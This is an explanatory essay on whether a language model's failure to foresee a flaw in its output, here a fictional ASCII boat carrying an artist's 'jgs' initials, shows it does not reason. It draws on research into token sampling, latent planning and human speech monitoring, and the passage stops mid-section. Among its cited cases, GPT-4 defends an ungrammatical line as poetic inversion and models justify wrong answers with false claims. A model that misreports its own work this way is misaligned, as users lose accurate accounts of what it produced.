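# Does a language model's failure to foresee its own output show that it does not reason about what it produces?

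## How a language model writes, and an example with a signature

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which small piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A model can produce something with an obvious flaw and then describe the flaw correctly when asked about it. Some people conclude that the model cannot have been reasoning about what it produced. Whether that follows depends partly on how these programs write.

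### The signature case

A user asks a chatbot for an original drawing of a boat, made of text characters, to print on cards. The model draws a small sailing boat on a row of waves and writes "jgs" after the last wave. When the user asks what the letters mean, the model immediately replies that they are the initials of Joan G. Stark, a real artist who made pictures out of text characters, that they credit her with the drawing, and that the boat may be a copy of her work. The model has received nothing new between the drawing and the explanation except the user's question.

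The case is fictional, but *What does this say*, an AI Weirdness blog post about chatbots and text pictures, describes a real exchange that is fairly similar. The blogger asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, to draw the phrase "Large language models are repositories of knowledge" in text characters and then rate the result. Bard drew a mangled cow, gave it 7 out of 10 and suggested arranging the words differently. The blogger guesses that the training data contained many cows from cowsay, a Linux command that prints them in that style. Bard missed the mistake even when rating the picture, so the exchange matches only the first half of the signature case. Image generators can also reproduce other people's marks. Toback (2026) reports in *Dreaming in Watermarks* that ChatGPT and Gemini answered the same prompt with the same picture and the same watermark.

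The letters "jgs", Stark's initials, mean a good deal to people who make ASCII art, which is drawing in text characters. Faure, in *About ASCII art and Jgs font*, calls Stark probably the most popular and prolific ASCII artist of the 1990s and 2000s. She started in 1995 in an online newsgroup and later put all her drawings on her own website. Her initials stayed on the drawings when people copied them because the community wanted them to. Hugging Face's *THE.ASCII.ART.EMPORIUM* reproduces the text of a 1998 campaign that asks anyone who copies or alters a drawing to leave the artist's initials on it, and asks people not to sell art they did not fully create. According to asciiart.eu's *Historic Archives*, which hold more than 125,000 newsgroup messages from 1993 to 2013, the artists still own their work and the rule about initials still applies.

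If the boat is Stark's, the user with the cards would be passing off her work by printing it as an original, and deleting the three letters would make that worse.

### Initials in the training text

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, which includes text drawings. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2025) assembled 5,135 such drawings to test models in *ASCIIBench*. They found many signatures and tags in the raw drawings and treated them as noise to remove. A developer who collects text from the whole web may not remove them. There are also ready-made collections, such as Hugging Face's *ASCII Art*, which includes 5,293 drawings by independent artists, all from the gallery at asciiart.eu.

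Datasets already formatted as conversations are more telling. One public set on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data, consists of short exchanges, each with an instruction to make ASCII art, a request, and a drawing as the reply. The requests "Pineapple", "Cheese", "Acorn" and, further on, "Alarm clock" each get a drawing with "jgs" in it, although none of them mentions Stark. In a second Hugging Face set, each request names a category, demands a drawing and forbids any other text. The first seven drawings of bats still contain "jgs". A model trained on such pairs learns, in effect, to treat the initials as part of the drawing and not as other text.

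The position of the initials also matters. In most of Stark's drawings in the first set, they are at the lower left, and the last few strokes of the picture come after them. In her Linux penguin, they touch the bird's foot. An egg by another artist, Hayley Jane Wakenshaw, ends with "hjw", as the fictional boat ends with "jgs". Nothing in the stored text marks which characters are the signature and which are part of the picture. Some drawings are also unsigned, including two pizzas under Stark's name.

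This evidence shows that text of the right kind is in circulation, some of it in a form made for training. Some requests in the first set also name the artist in full ("Windows logo by Joan Stark") and are paired with a drawing that includes "jgs", so the same data could teach a model both to write the initials and whose they are. The evidence doesn't show what any particular model learned from, which developers seldom publish.

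People who build on these models sometimes put the etiquette in writing. Nous Research's *ascii-art*, a file of instructions for an AI agent, requires the agent to preserve initials such as "jgs" when it takes a drawing from a gallery. The rules for drawings that the model makes up itself cover width, height and font, but don't mention initials.

### Tokens, forward passes and sampling

Before a model reads text, software cuts it into *tokens*, the units in which the model reads and writes. A token can be a word, part of a word or, in a drawing, a short run of symbols and spaces. Jia, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *ASCIIEval*, tested models on recognising 3,526 text drawings, which average about 636 characters and about 300 tokens, or roughly two characters per token. One small dog comes to 13 tokens. The researchers suspect that these drawings are hard for models because cutting them into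 tokens destroys their vertical arrangement. A person sees a boat's mast as one line, but the model's input has a separate stroke for each row, with many tokens between one stroke and the next.

To write, the model runs a *forward pass*. The network takes all the text so far and computes, layer by layer, a long list of numbers at each token position. These numbers are the *hidden states*. The computation at one position can use the hidden states at earlier positions but never those at later ones. At the last position the network produces a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

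p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j) / T)

T, the temperature, is a setting outside the network. At T = 1 the probabilities are the ones the network computed, and as T approaches zero nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest score. A program then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called *sampling*. The program adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This loop is called autoregressive generation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes billions of computations for every word.

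The loop carries over more than the words. Later text cannot change the hidden states at earlier positions, so software can store them and the network can reuse them at every later step. Whatever the network computed at the word "original" in the user's request is still available some three hundred tokens later, at the last wave. The same network run on the same text gives the same numbers, so the stored states add no information beyond the text, but the next step can build on them instead of processing the text from scratch.

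A network scores tokens using a huge set of adjustable numbers, which developers set in stages. In the first stage, the network predicts each next token in existing text. The penalty for a prediction is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a drawing in the training text continues with the letter "j". If the network gave "j" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69; if it gave 0.01, the penalty is 4.61. Training then adjusts the numbers so that "j" becomes more likely in similar contexts. Tokens that form the initials in a signature count toward the total penalty in the same way as tokens that depict waves.

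Developers then train the network on preferred behaviour. They give it example conversations to imitate, and they have people or automated graders judge its answers, then adjust it to make answers like those the graders preferred more likely. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that draws a boat on request. This second stage could also teach a model to leave out other people's initials, provided the graders notice them and don't mistake "jgs" for part of the water.

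### The last tokens of the boat

Suppose the model has drawn everything through the last wave, and its vocabulary splits the initials into two tokens, "j" and "gs". The probabilities in the table are invented.

| The text so far ends with | Likely next tokens | Token picked |
|---|---|---|
| the last wave | a few spaces 0.40; end of reply 0.35; new line 0.15; anything else 0.10 | a few spaces |
| the spaces | "j" 0.55; another wave 0.12; "h" 0.10; anything else 0.23 | "j" |
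| "j" | "gs" 0.96; anything else 0.04 | "gs" |
| "jgs" | end of reply 0.90; new line 0.08; anything else 0.02 | end of reply |

Each row is a separate forward pass. "End of reply" is a special token that closes the model's turn. It follows every drawing in the first Hugging Face set.

In the first row, the probabilities are close because the reply could well stop after the last stroke, but a signature could also begin in the gap that follows. In the second row, "j" is the most likely pick because, in this example, many boats like this one in the training text were Stark's. By the third row, the next pick is almost certain, since a lone "j" at the foot of a text drawing has one very common continuation. The model produces the signature through a series of picks, with most of the uncertainty in the first two, though someone watching the screen would say that it signed the drawing, as if that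 were a single act.

Multiplying the probabilities along the rows gives 0.40 × 0.55 × 0.96 × 0.90, or about 0.19. If the model finished the same boat a hundred times at T = 1, about nineteen of the boats would end exactly like this, and about thirty-five would stop at the last wave with no initials. With the temperature close to zero, practically all hundred would carry "jgs", because the most likely token is almost always selected. The network and its hidden states at the last wave are the same in both cases.

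The model could have produced the same table of probabilities in different ways. The 0.55 for "j" might reflect little more than a gap after some waves, or it might also rest on hidden states that had represented the drawing as Stark's since halfway up the mast.

When the user asks about the letters, the model follows the same procedure, but the text it reads now includes the "jgs" it wrote earlier, alongside the request for something original and the plan to print cards. Because the question is about those initials, a correct account of who "jgs" was is a likely continuation if the training text contained enough information about her.

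### Answering at once and reasoning first

In the signature case, the model answers immediately, so its first tokens are already part of the boat. Many models can also produce *written reasoning*, or a chain of thought, which is text that works out the answer before the model gives it. Anthropic says Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, can "think out loud" at length before giving a final answer, often with better results.

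Written reasoning consists of tokens that the program samples in the same way as any others, and their hidden states remain available afterwards. But the model's input now includes text about the drawing before the drawing starts. The model might write that the user wants an original, so the picture should not carry anyone's initials. At the last wave, having that sentence in the input may lower the probability of "j" from 0.55 to almost zero. The model might even draft the whole boat in its reasoning, notice the initials and leave them out of the final version. It might also reason only about the shape of the sail and still write "jgs".

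## The argument from lack of foresight, premise by premise

Someone who thinks the model in the signature case was not reasoning can argue as follows:

1. The output has an obvious problem: a drawing that was supposed to be original carries a real artist's initials.
2. The model can recognise that problem when asked.
3. The model did not anticipate the problem.
4. Whoever reasons about what they produce anticipates obvious problems that they can recognise.
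5. So the model was not reasoning about what it produced.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows. A reasoner would have anticipated the initials and the model did not, so it was not reasoning on this occasion. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise or show that a word changes meaning between premises.

### Ruling out ignorance

Without premise 2, ignorance could explain why the model included "jgs" in its drawing. A person who had never heard of Joan Stark could think hard about each line of the boat and still copy "jgs" from an old drawing, perhaps taking it for seaweed. Nobody would conclude that this person wasn't thinking. But the model explains the letters correctly as soon as the user asks, so it does know what they mean.

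Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 and the model then behind ChatGPT 1,500 yes/no questions about whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and, when that answer was wrong, justified it with a false claim. GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime on the grounds that 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). When asked about the false claims alone in a new session, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own and ChatGPT 67%. Every claim checked this way was false, so a habit of answering "no" would also have scored well, and the new question pointed directly to the mistake. Even so, most of these errors are hard to attribute to missing knowledge.

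Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, similarly argues that errors in newer open models reflect how a model commits to one of several candidates, as well as what it doesn't know. In the Qwen3 family, a claim was more likely to be false after a false claim than after a true one, by a factor that rose from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in an 8-billion-parameter model. Chakrabarti also tested a detector that samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning, and it responded about 30% less strongly to later false claims in a run than to the first. So a model can give little sign of uncertainty while writing something false. The study compared each model with a stronger one and didn't ask the models about their own claims, so it supports premise 2 only indirectly.

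### Four meanings of "anticipate"

Premises 3 and 4 both use the word "anticipate", which can mean at least four things here.

A *forecast* is a statement of what the output will contain, made before the model produces it. For example, before drawing the boat, the model might have written that the drawing would end with an artist's initials.

An *advance representation* is information in the hidden states about content that the model has not yet written. Researchers look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a given fact from hidden states. If a probe could predict "jgs" from the hidden states halfway up the mast, the model had an advance representation of it.

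*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for a *latent plan*. An internal representation of a word must cause the model to write that word later, and also to write text before it that suits it. In the paper's example, a model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". If it plans to write "accountant", that plan should cause it to write "an" rather than "a" first.

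They set the second condition because finding a future word in the hidden states is not enough to show planning. A probe could probably predict many tokens ahead in a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and counting like that takes no planning. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar test, which suppresses the representation of the later word, lets the model continue, and checks whether the words leading up to it change. For the boat, a plan to write "jgs" would have to affect some earlier part of the drawing, for example by making the model leave a gap after the last wave.

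An *advance evaluation* means registering that something would be a problem before writing it. Here, some part of the network would have to register that another person's initials conflict with the request for an original drawing.

A model can have any of these without the others. It might represent "jgs" from halfway up the mast, leave a gap for it and write it, without registering any conflict with the word "original". It might register at the start that an original shouldn't carry anyone's initials, without yet representing "jgs". And it could forecast correctly from general knowledge of how text drawings end.

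The argument is valid only if "anticipate" means the same thing in premises 3 and 4. Suppose a critic supports premise 3 by noting that the model never warned the user about the initials, and premise 4 by saying that a careful artist would notice them before drawing. The first point is about a forecast and the second is about an advance evaluation. Both could be true and the conclusion still false, because the model could have noticed the initials without mentioning them, just as a driver may see a pothole without warning anyone.

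The table keeps the meaning fixed.

| Meaning of "anticipate" | Is premise 3 true of the boat? | What premise 4 says about reasoners |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Yes, but nobody asked for a forecast | They announce obvious problems beforehand |
| Advance representation | Unknown without a probe | They have information about the problematic part before producing it |
| Latent plan | Unknown without changing the hidden states and watching the output | They shape earlier parts to suit the problematic part |
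| Advance evaluation | Probably | They register obvious problems before producing them |

If foresight means a forecast, premise 4 is clearly false, since people often write letters without announcing what will be wrong with them. If it means a latent plan, the premise is odd, because a careful artist would hardly plan to add someone else's initials. Advance representation has a similar weakness, because it concerns the letters themselves and the argument is about what is wrong with them. The best version of the argument therefore takes foresight to mean advance evaluation throughout.

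Even then, the conversation doesn't settle premise 3. A model that had registered the conflict would presumably have been less likely to write the initials, so their appearance is some evidence that it hadn't. But the network could register a conflict and still give "j" a high probability, or the sampling program could pick a token the network had scored low. Only experiments on hidden states could distinguish these cases.

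### Do reasoners always see it coming?

Premise 4 doesn't follow from the usual philosophical accounts of reasoning. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) discusses a demanding one by Paul Boghossian, on which a person who infers a conclusion must *take* the premises to support it. This condition concerns how the person gets from premises to conclusion, and doesn't require them to foresee flaws in what they then say or make. Boghossian's account also allows that people make bad inferences and that others can hold them responsible for these. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum disagree with him and think that much ordinary inference doesn't require explicit taking. On either view, someone can reason and still overlook something obvious.

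So premise 4 is a claim about how reasoners generally perform, and it needs evidence, most obviously from human speech. The weaker premise that reasoners *usually* anticipate obvious problems is easier to believe, but it makes the conclusion only probable.

The user picks out three characters from several hundred and asks what they mean. A problem that is "obvious" to someone who has just read that question may not be obvious to someone drawing waves.

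The computer scientist Yann LeCun has said something close to premise 4. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he complained that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and called this "a very bad way to produce an action". LeCun was talking about systems that act in the world, and he wants them to predict the state of the world after an action. His point is also about acting well, and a chess player who never looks ahead will play badly but may still have a reason for each move.

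### GPT-4's missing plans

Much of the argument's appeal goes back to GPT-4. In 2023, Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on an early version of the model. They were impressed with it overall, but they also described a lack of planning, which they linked to its writing one word at a time.

In one example, GPT-4 said there are 13 prime numbers between 150 and 250. When asked to list them and count again, it did so and correctly said 18. It also said that 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 is 88, when the answer is 92. On sums of this form with single-digit numbers, it was right only 58% of the time, but it did far better when told to write out the intermediate steps.

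In another test, GPT-4 had to write a short poem whose last sentence used the words of the first in reverse order and was still grammatical. It opened with "I heard his voice across the crowd", so to reverse the words it had to end with the ungrammatical "Crowd the across voice his heard I".

These examples show different failures. With the primes and the sums, GPT-4 answered before doing the work, and writing out the work helped. The poem required it to choose the first line with the last one in mind, which is much closer to a latent plan. The poem also fits premise 2 badly, because GPT-4 defended the last line as poetic inversion when the researchers asked it to explain why the line was grammatical.

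*Anticipation in LLMs*, a post from the GPT-4 period, links foresight to reasoning more directly. It describes asking GPT-4 to combine three functions (square a number, add 2, multiply by 3) so that 4 became 50. The right order is to square, multiply by 3 and add 2. GPT-4 answered with multiply, add and then square, and when asked for the value of that combination, it correctly said 196. It also reliably failed to unscramble "broke he saw the" into "he broke the saw", because it tended to use "saw" as a verb and then had nowhere to put "broke".

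The post concludes, with some caution, that GPT-4 probably didn't think ahead on these tasks. It also notes that GPT-4 could find the right combination of functions if told to try several before answering, and that people may well solve such puzzles the same way. The results are also hard to use in the argument from lack of foresight, because the post defines anticipation as a kind of reasoning about possible continuations. By that definition, a failure to anticipate is a failure to do that kind of reasoning. Whether the model was reasoning in some other way remains open.

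People discussing GPT-4's mistakes online later complained that models have no private buffer for trying out text. A person asked for a sentence whose third word begins with "c" can pause after the second word, think of some candidates and write down only one that fits. GPT-4 had to write something, and if the most likely word began with "a", it might write that and notice the error only when asked to check.

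Jahrens and Martinetz (2025), in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, give a mathematical argument in the same spirit. They imagine a user who tells a chatbot to choose rock, paper or scissors in secret. The chatbot reports that it has chosen, but its hidden states add no information to the text so far. In the notation of information theory, where X is the text and Y is the next output, this is

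I(State; Y | X) = 0

If the text leaves all three options likely, there is no hidden choice anywhere in the network, and sampling determines which one appears. For example, a chatbot claimed to have thought of an actor. In two continuations sampled from the same conversation, the actor was Keanu Reeves. In a third, the user guessed Keanu Reeves and the chatbot said no.

This argument works well against a secret, arbitrary choice but less well against reasoning in general, because Jahrens and Martinetz count something as a thought only if the visible text does not determine it. A network that worked out from the request that it should leave out the initials would have no thought in this sense, however well it reasoned. They also concede that written reasoning hidden from the user lets a model make a choice and build on it, provided it can express that choice in language. This also answers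 much of the private-buffer complaint for models that write reasoning before they reply.

### From an unchecked signature to no mind

People who use the argument draw different conclusions from it. The table lists four, from weakest to strongest. Each needs everything above it plus one more premise.

| Conclusion | Extra premise |
|---|---|
| The model did not check the initials before writing them | None, if premise 3 is about advance evaluation |
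| The model deliberated about nothing in the drawing | A producer who misses one obvious problem has weighed nothing else either |
| The model never reasons | What is true of this drawing is true of all the model's outputs |
| The model has no mind | Anything with a mind can reason |

The weakest conclusion is quite likely true, and it is the one that matters to a user about to print the cards.

Deliberating means considering an option and the reasons for or against it before settling on it. The extra premise for the second conclusion is false of people. An editor can spend an hour on the wording of a page and miss a misspelt name in the headline. A model's reasoning could be just as selective. In the signature case the model answers at once, without deliberating in writing, so any deliberation would have to happen in its hidden states.

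The third conclusion generalises from one bad drawing to everything a model writes. Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* objects to a similar step in the wider debate, arguing that individual failures can't prove that an ability is absent. Premise 2 adds another difficulty, because the model's correct explanation of the initials is also an output, so a critic has to show that no reasoning went into it either.

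Careful sceptics don't rely on single failures. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, starts from definitions on which reasoning is logical and systematic thinking. Højer treats a model as a function that turns each text x into a probability distribution κ(· | x) over next tokens. If the model were logical, rewording the text in a way t that preserves its logic should hardly change those probabilities:

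V(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

V is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of tokens. After the same drawing, "j" should therefore be about equally likely whether the prompt asks for "an original boat" or "a boat nobody has drawn before". Training rewards a model for matching its training text and doesn't guarantee a small ε, so Højer concludes that what looks like reasoning is statistical regularity. Højer knows that leading models now write long chains of thought before answering, but regards this as a fact about the format of their output.

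The weak point is how much consistency reasoning requires. If it requires a guarantee of consistency, people don't reason either, because their choices change with the wording of a problem. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, from whom Højer takes the idea of invariance, became famous partly for showing this.

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models can't be morally responsible for what they write, because responsibility requires an agent whose states mean something to the agent itself and who can own an action as a commitment. The argument covers models that write out their reasoning. Such a model may generate several candidates and select one by likelihood, consistency or an outside score, but Keshet holds that this is not deliberation, because the model doesn't recognise reasons as reasons. The argument doesn't depend on foresight. Keshet's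 verdict would be the same if the model had caught the initials in its written reasoning and removed them, so the signature case doesn't support that verdict.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, come closer to the argument from lack of foresight. They hold that a model on its own generates plausible candidates without validating them, and lacks a check on the consistency of its own reasoning. They cite a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted fallacious arguments unless explicitly prompted to criticise them. This again combines premises 2 and 3, and suggests that the models could perform a check but didn't start one without a prompt. The test is good evidence that a check was missing, but weaker evidence that no reasoning took place.

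Part of this dispute is about what "reason" means. *Language and Thought* (2025) replies that people are using the word in a different sense when they deny that models reason because models lack the right mental states or connections to the world. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) likewise holds that the old picture of models as parrots no longer fits those that work through problems. But written reasoning doesn't prove that a model deliberated. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a study of open models in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had minimal causal effect on the answers to maths questions.

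The last conclusion depends on the premise that anything with a mind can reason. A newborn probably feels pain and hunger long before it can reason about anything it makes, which counts against that premise.

Whether the model is conscious, in the sense of having experiences, is a separate question. A critic who inferred from the signature that it is not would have to assume that a conscious producer would have noticed the initials. But conscious people overlook similar mistakes, such as writing the wrong year on forms in January.

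## What human speakers know before they speak

According to premise 4, anyone who reasons about what they produce anticipates obvious problems they can recognise. People are the clearest example of beings that reason, so the premise must hold for them.

### Ryle's regress

Philosophers argued about a broader version of this idea long before chatbots existed. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, attacked what he called the intellectualist legend. On this view, an action is intelligent only because the person first thought intelligently about how to do it. Applied to writing a letter, his objection goes like this:

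1. Suppose that to write a letter intelligently, a person must first consider intelligently how to write it.
2. Considering how to write a letter is also something that people do well or badly.
3. So considering it intelligently requires an earlier act of intelligent considering, which requires another one before that.

Nobody could ever start the letter. In an address on the same subject, Ryle compared this to a world where nobody can get a loan because nobody has any money. Some acts therefore have to be intelligent without getting their intelligence from an earlier act.

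Ryle also thought the legend failed because considering a rule is different from applying it. An illustrator might remind herself that an original drawing shouldn't carry anyone else's initials, and then add someone else's out of habit. Applying the rule takes something more than considering it, and by the legend's definition that can't be an exercise of intelligence.

The regress proves that intelligent action doesn't always need a prior act of thought, but some actions may still need one. A builder who pours a foundation without first measuring the plot has been careless, even if she pours it well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* describes Ryle's position as similarly limited, saying he denies both that intelligence requires specific internal acts and that people call practical activities clever only because such acts accompany them.

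How much Ryle's argument weakens premise 4 depends on what "anticipate" means. If it means forecasting, the regress starts again, because a forecast is also something a person produces and can contain an obvious mistake. Reasoners who had to forecast every obvious problem would also have to forecast the problems in their forecasts. Advance evaluation avoids this regress because registering a problem need not be a separate act that a person does well or badly. Someone who notices a missing step on a staircase doesn't first consider how to notice it. So the best version of premise 4, which takes "anticipate" to mean advance evaluation, survives Ryle's argument.

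The philosopher Jason Stanley defends intellectualism in a similar way. He argues that automatic mechanisms can bring knowledge to bear on an action, so the regress stops without a further act of thought. *Problems with Intellectualism* objects that this can't adequately explain skilful action. The objection has some force, because if an automatic mechanism selects the right knowledge at the right moment, much of the skill seems to belong to the mechanism. Other defenders say an action is intelligent because of a mental state of grasping some truth, which doesn't have to be an act. According to the encyclopedia, they can't simply assume such states in an argument with Ryle, since he questioned that whole way of explaining intelligence.

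Jerry Fodor took up the same dispute on behalf of cognitive psychology, which explains behaviour by processes inside the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, Fodor admitted in 1975 that he was in trouble if Ryle was right to reject mechanistic answers to these questions, and he worked hard on a reply. But both sides can accept that people sometimes act intelligently without deliberating first. Experiments can test how often people notice problems beforehand.

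### From message to sound

Most of the relevant experiments are about speech. Speech is a fairer comparison with the boat than careful writing is because, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, speakers are usually under time pressure and have less chance to edit than writers.

Speakers can have a word available before its turn in the sentence. Ferreira (1993) gives the example of a slip of the tongue, "breakfast is the Wheaties of champions". The speaker must already have had "breakfast" available, or it could not have come out early. The slip counts against the view, once held by many psychologists, that each word in a sentence triggers the next. Ferreira describes how Karl Lashley challenged that view in 1951, but some people now picture language models in much the same way. In the terms used for models, the speaker had an advance representation of "breakfast", though it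 evidently didn't prevent the mistake.

Willem Levelt's *The ability to speak* (1995) divides speaking into stages. The speaker first prepares a message, deciding what to express and in what order. Someone describing their home, for instance, usually imagines walking through it and mentions the rooms along the way. The speaker then finds words that fit the message and arranges them grammatically. Next, the speaker retrieves the sounds of those words and builds syllables, and finally the lungs, larynx and mouth produce the speech. People retrieve two or three words a second, mostly automatically, while giving most of their attention to the content.

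Mistakes can enter at a late stage even when the message is right. Levelt's example is "Seymour sliced the knife with a salami", in which two nouns have changed places and the grammar is still perfect. He also describes a model by Ardi Roelofs of how people choose words. When someone names a picture of a sheep, the concept activates the word "sheep" strongly and, through shared associations such as milk, the word "goat" weakly. The probability of choosing "sheep" at a given moment is

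P(sheep) = a(sheep) / Σⱼ a(j)

where a(j) is the activation of word j, and the sum covers all the words active at that moment. "Goat" therefore has a small chance of winning even though the speaker is thinking of a sheep. The model fits measurements of how quickly people name pictures, although that doesn't prove that every wrong word arises this way. If the theory is right, people, like language models, sometimes produce an option that their own system rated low.

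Levelt's last component is monitoring. Speakers listen to what they say aloud, and they can also check *inner speech*, the plan for the sounds they are about to make. He thinks they do both with the system they use to understand other people. Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, argues that speakers have little or no access to the steps that produce their words, but they know what they meant and can compare it with the result. Language models, too, sometimes give mistaken accounts of how they reached an answer.

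Levelt based this on recordings of 53 Dutch speakers describing patterns of coloured dots so that a listener could draw them. The speakers corrected or interrupted themselves 959 times in 2,809 descriptions. In 236 of these cases they only hesitated or repeated something, as in "Then right, uh, grey". Levelt takes some of these hesitations as evidence that people can notice a problem in what they are about to say, though there is usually no way to tell what the problem was.

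The colours provide a more direct test of premise 4. Speakers corrected 218 wrong colours and left another 254 uncorrected, a correction rate of only 46%. They corrected about 57% of errors at the end of a phrase, but only about 15% of those well before the end. They had already said at least part of each error they corrected. Some speakers may have misread a dot, or noticed a mistake and let it go, so the percentages don't measure detection exactly. But naming the right colours was central to the task, and nobody would conclude that these people weren't reasoning about the patterns.

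Slips of the tongue are rare in ordinary speech. Levelt (1993) cites a count of 191 slips, 86 of them wrong word choices, in 200,000 spoken words. This gives only weak support to the claim that reasoners *usually* anticipate obvious problems, because the rate could also be low if the earlier stages of speech production seldom make errors for a monitor to catch.

### Starting a sentence before finishing the sum

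People can also choose how much to work out before they speak. In *How Incremental Is Language Production?*, Ferreira and Swets (2002) asked participants to add pairs of two-digit numbers, such as 21 + 22. One group said only the sum, another said "Forty-three is the answer", and a third said "The answer is forty-three". The third group could have started speaking immediately and done the addition during the first three words.

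With no reason to hurry, speakers in all three groups worked out the answer before they started talking. On addition problems that required no carrying, each group waited about 2.3 seconds before speaking. They waited longer when either the tens or the ones were harder to add, even if the sum came last in the sentence.

In the second experiment, a bar on the screen shrank over two to four seconds, and the computer beeped if it ran out before the participant spoke. Everyone now had to begin with "The answer is". The average wait dropped to 634 milliseconds on the same kind of problem, and 96% of answers were still correct. Participants waited slightly longer when the ones digits were harder to add (647 milliseconds, against 621), so they had begun working on the end of the sentence before they started it. They also took longer to say "The answer is" on these problems (771 milliseconds, against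 729), which suggests that they were still calculating while they spoke.

Ferreira and Swets conclude that speakers control how far ahead they plan, although speakers planned to some extent even under pressure. Someone two words into a hurried answer is doing arithmetic even if she knows only that a number is coming and not yet which one. GPT-4's answer about the primes differed because it gave the total first and listed the numbers afterwards.

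These timings show when people work out what to say, but not whether they check it for mistakes before they speak.

### Hearing a word one did not say

In Levelt's account, speakers form a message first, then check their words against it. *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* argues instead that speakers sometimes start talking before they have settled the full meaning, and learn part of it by listening to themselves.

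*Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback* (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that made people hear themselves say the wrong word. The researchers analysed data from 78 Swedish speakers, who wore sound-blocking headsets while taking a Stroop test. The names of colours appeared on a screen in coloured letters, and participants had to name the colour of the letters and ignore the word. If "green" appeared in grey letters, the right answer was "grey".

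The researchers secretly recorded some of the answers and planned four swaps for each participant during the 250-word test. In a swap, the participant would say "grey" and, at almost the same moment, hear a recording of themselves saying "green", or the other way round. The Swedish words, *grå* and *grön*, sound similar. The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen.

If speakers compare each word with a clear intention, they should notice a completely different word. But when the timing was close to ideal, participants detected only 32% of the swaps, and that figure includes vague suspicions, some of which they mentioned only after the researchers had revealed the trick. Across all timings, participants accepted the inserted word as their own in 85% of undetected swaps. Some answered "green", while others corrected themselves, or gave the right answer and later explained that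 they had been correcting a mistake they thought they had made.

Critics recalculated the detection rate as 73% and argued that hearing oneself is therefore unlikely to be a main source of self-understanding. They also objected that the headset didn't reproduce how people normally hear their own voice, which is partly through the bones of the head, and that the Stroop test makes unusual demands on attention.

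In *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015) replied that the higher figure included trials they had reasons to leave out. Participants who had noticed one swap started listening for others, so the researchers had excluded the 129 trials that came after a first detection. When they counted only each participant's first swap, including badly timed ones, the detection rate was 38%. They also thought the Stroop test made monitoring unnaturally easy, because each trial had one right answer and the participant had just seen it.

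The figure for first swaps is probably the most useful, since participants had no reason yet to listen for a trick. Most of them missed the swap. But the words sounded alike and were both plausible, and Lind and colleagues expect that people who named a picture of a cat would not accept "mat" in their own voice. The participants had also said the right colour, so they must have selected the right word before speaking. The researchers allow that speakers may also check their words internally, and that the sound of their voice can override this check. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that speakers don't reliably check every word against a detailed preview, but it doesn't show that they speak without any intention.

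### Last year's date

On 6 January 2026, a tenant writes to her landlord about a deposit. She quotes the lease, works out how much he owes her, and removes a complaint about the boiler because it would distract from her main point. Then she signs the letter and dates it "6 January 2025". When the landlord asks about the date, she immediately says it should be 2026.

The first three premises are true of her. The letter has an obvious problem, she can recognise it, and she didn't anticipate it. If premise 4 were also true, she could not have been reasoning about the letter. But she was, so premise 4 is false as a claim about all reasoners and all obvious problems.

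Her mistake also has an ordinary explanation, since she had been writing "2025" for a year and it had always been right. Like Stark's initials under the boat, the date usually fit the context but appeared where it shouldn't have. Habit in a person and prediction in a network may still work differently.

A sceptic might say that the tenant was reasoning about the deposit and not about the date. That is probably true, but then her mistake is evidence only about how she wrote the date, and the same goes for the model's initials. (Whether she wrote the wrong year intentionally, or only meant to write the date, is the sort of question that Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson asked about action.)

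The tenant's calculation and the complaint she removed are independent evidence that she was reasoning, but the finished boat comes with no comparable evidence. Her example shows that someone can reason and still make an obvious mistake they didn't foresee, but it doesn't show that the model reasoned.

### Knowing the gist and stopping midway

The sceptic's best reply is that people usually know roughly what they are saying and why, even when they haven't chosen every word. Brown-Schmidt and Konopka (2015) point out that speakers can grasp the basic content of a simple picture within a few hundred milliseconds. So in many experiments that seem to show people planning in small pieces, the speakers may have had the whole message ready and worked out only the wording as they went.

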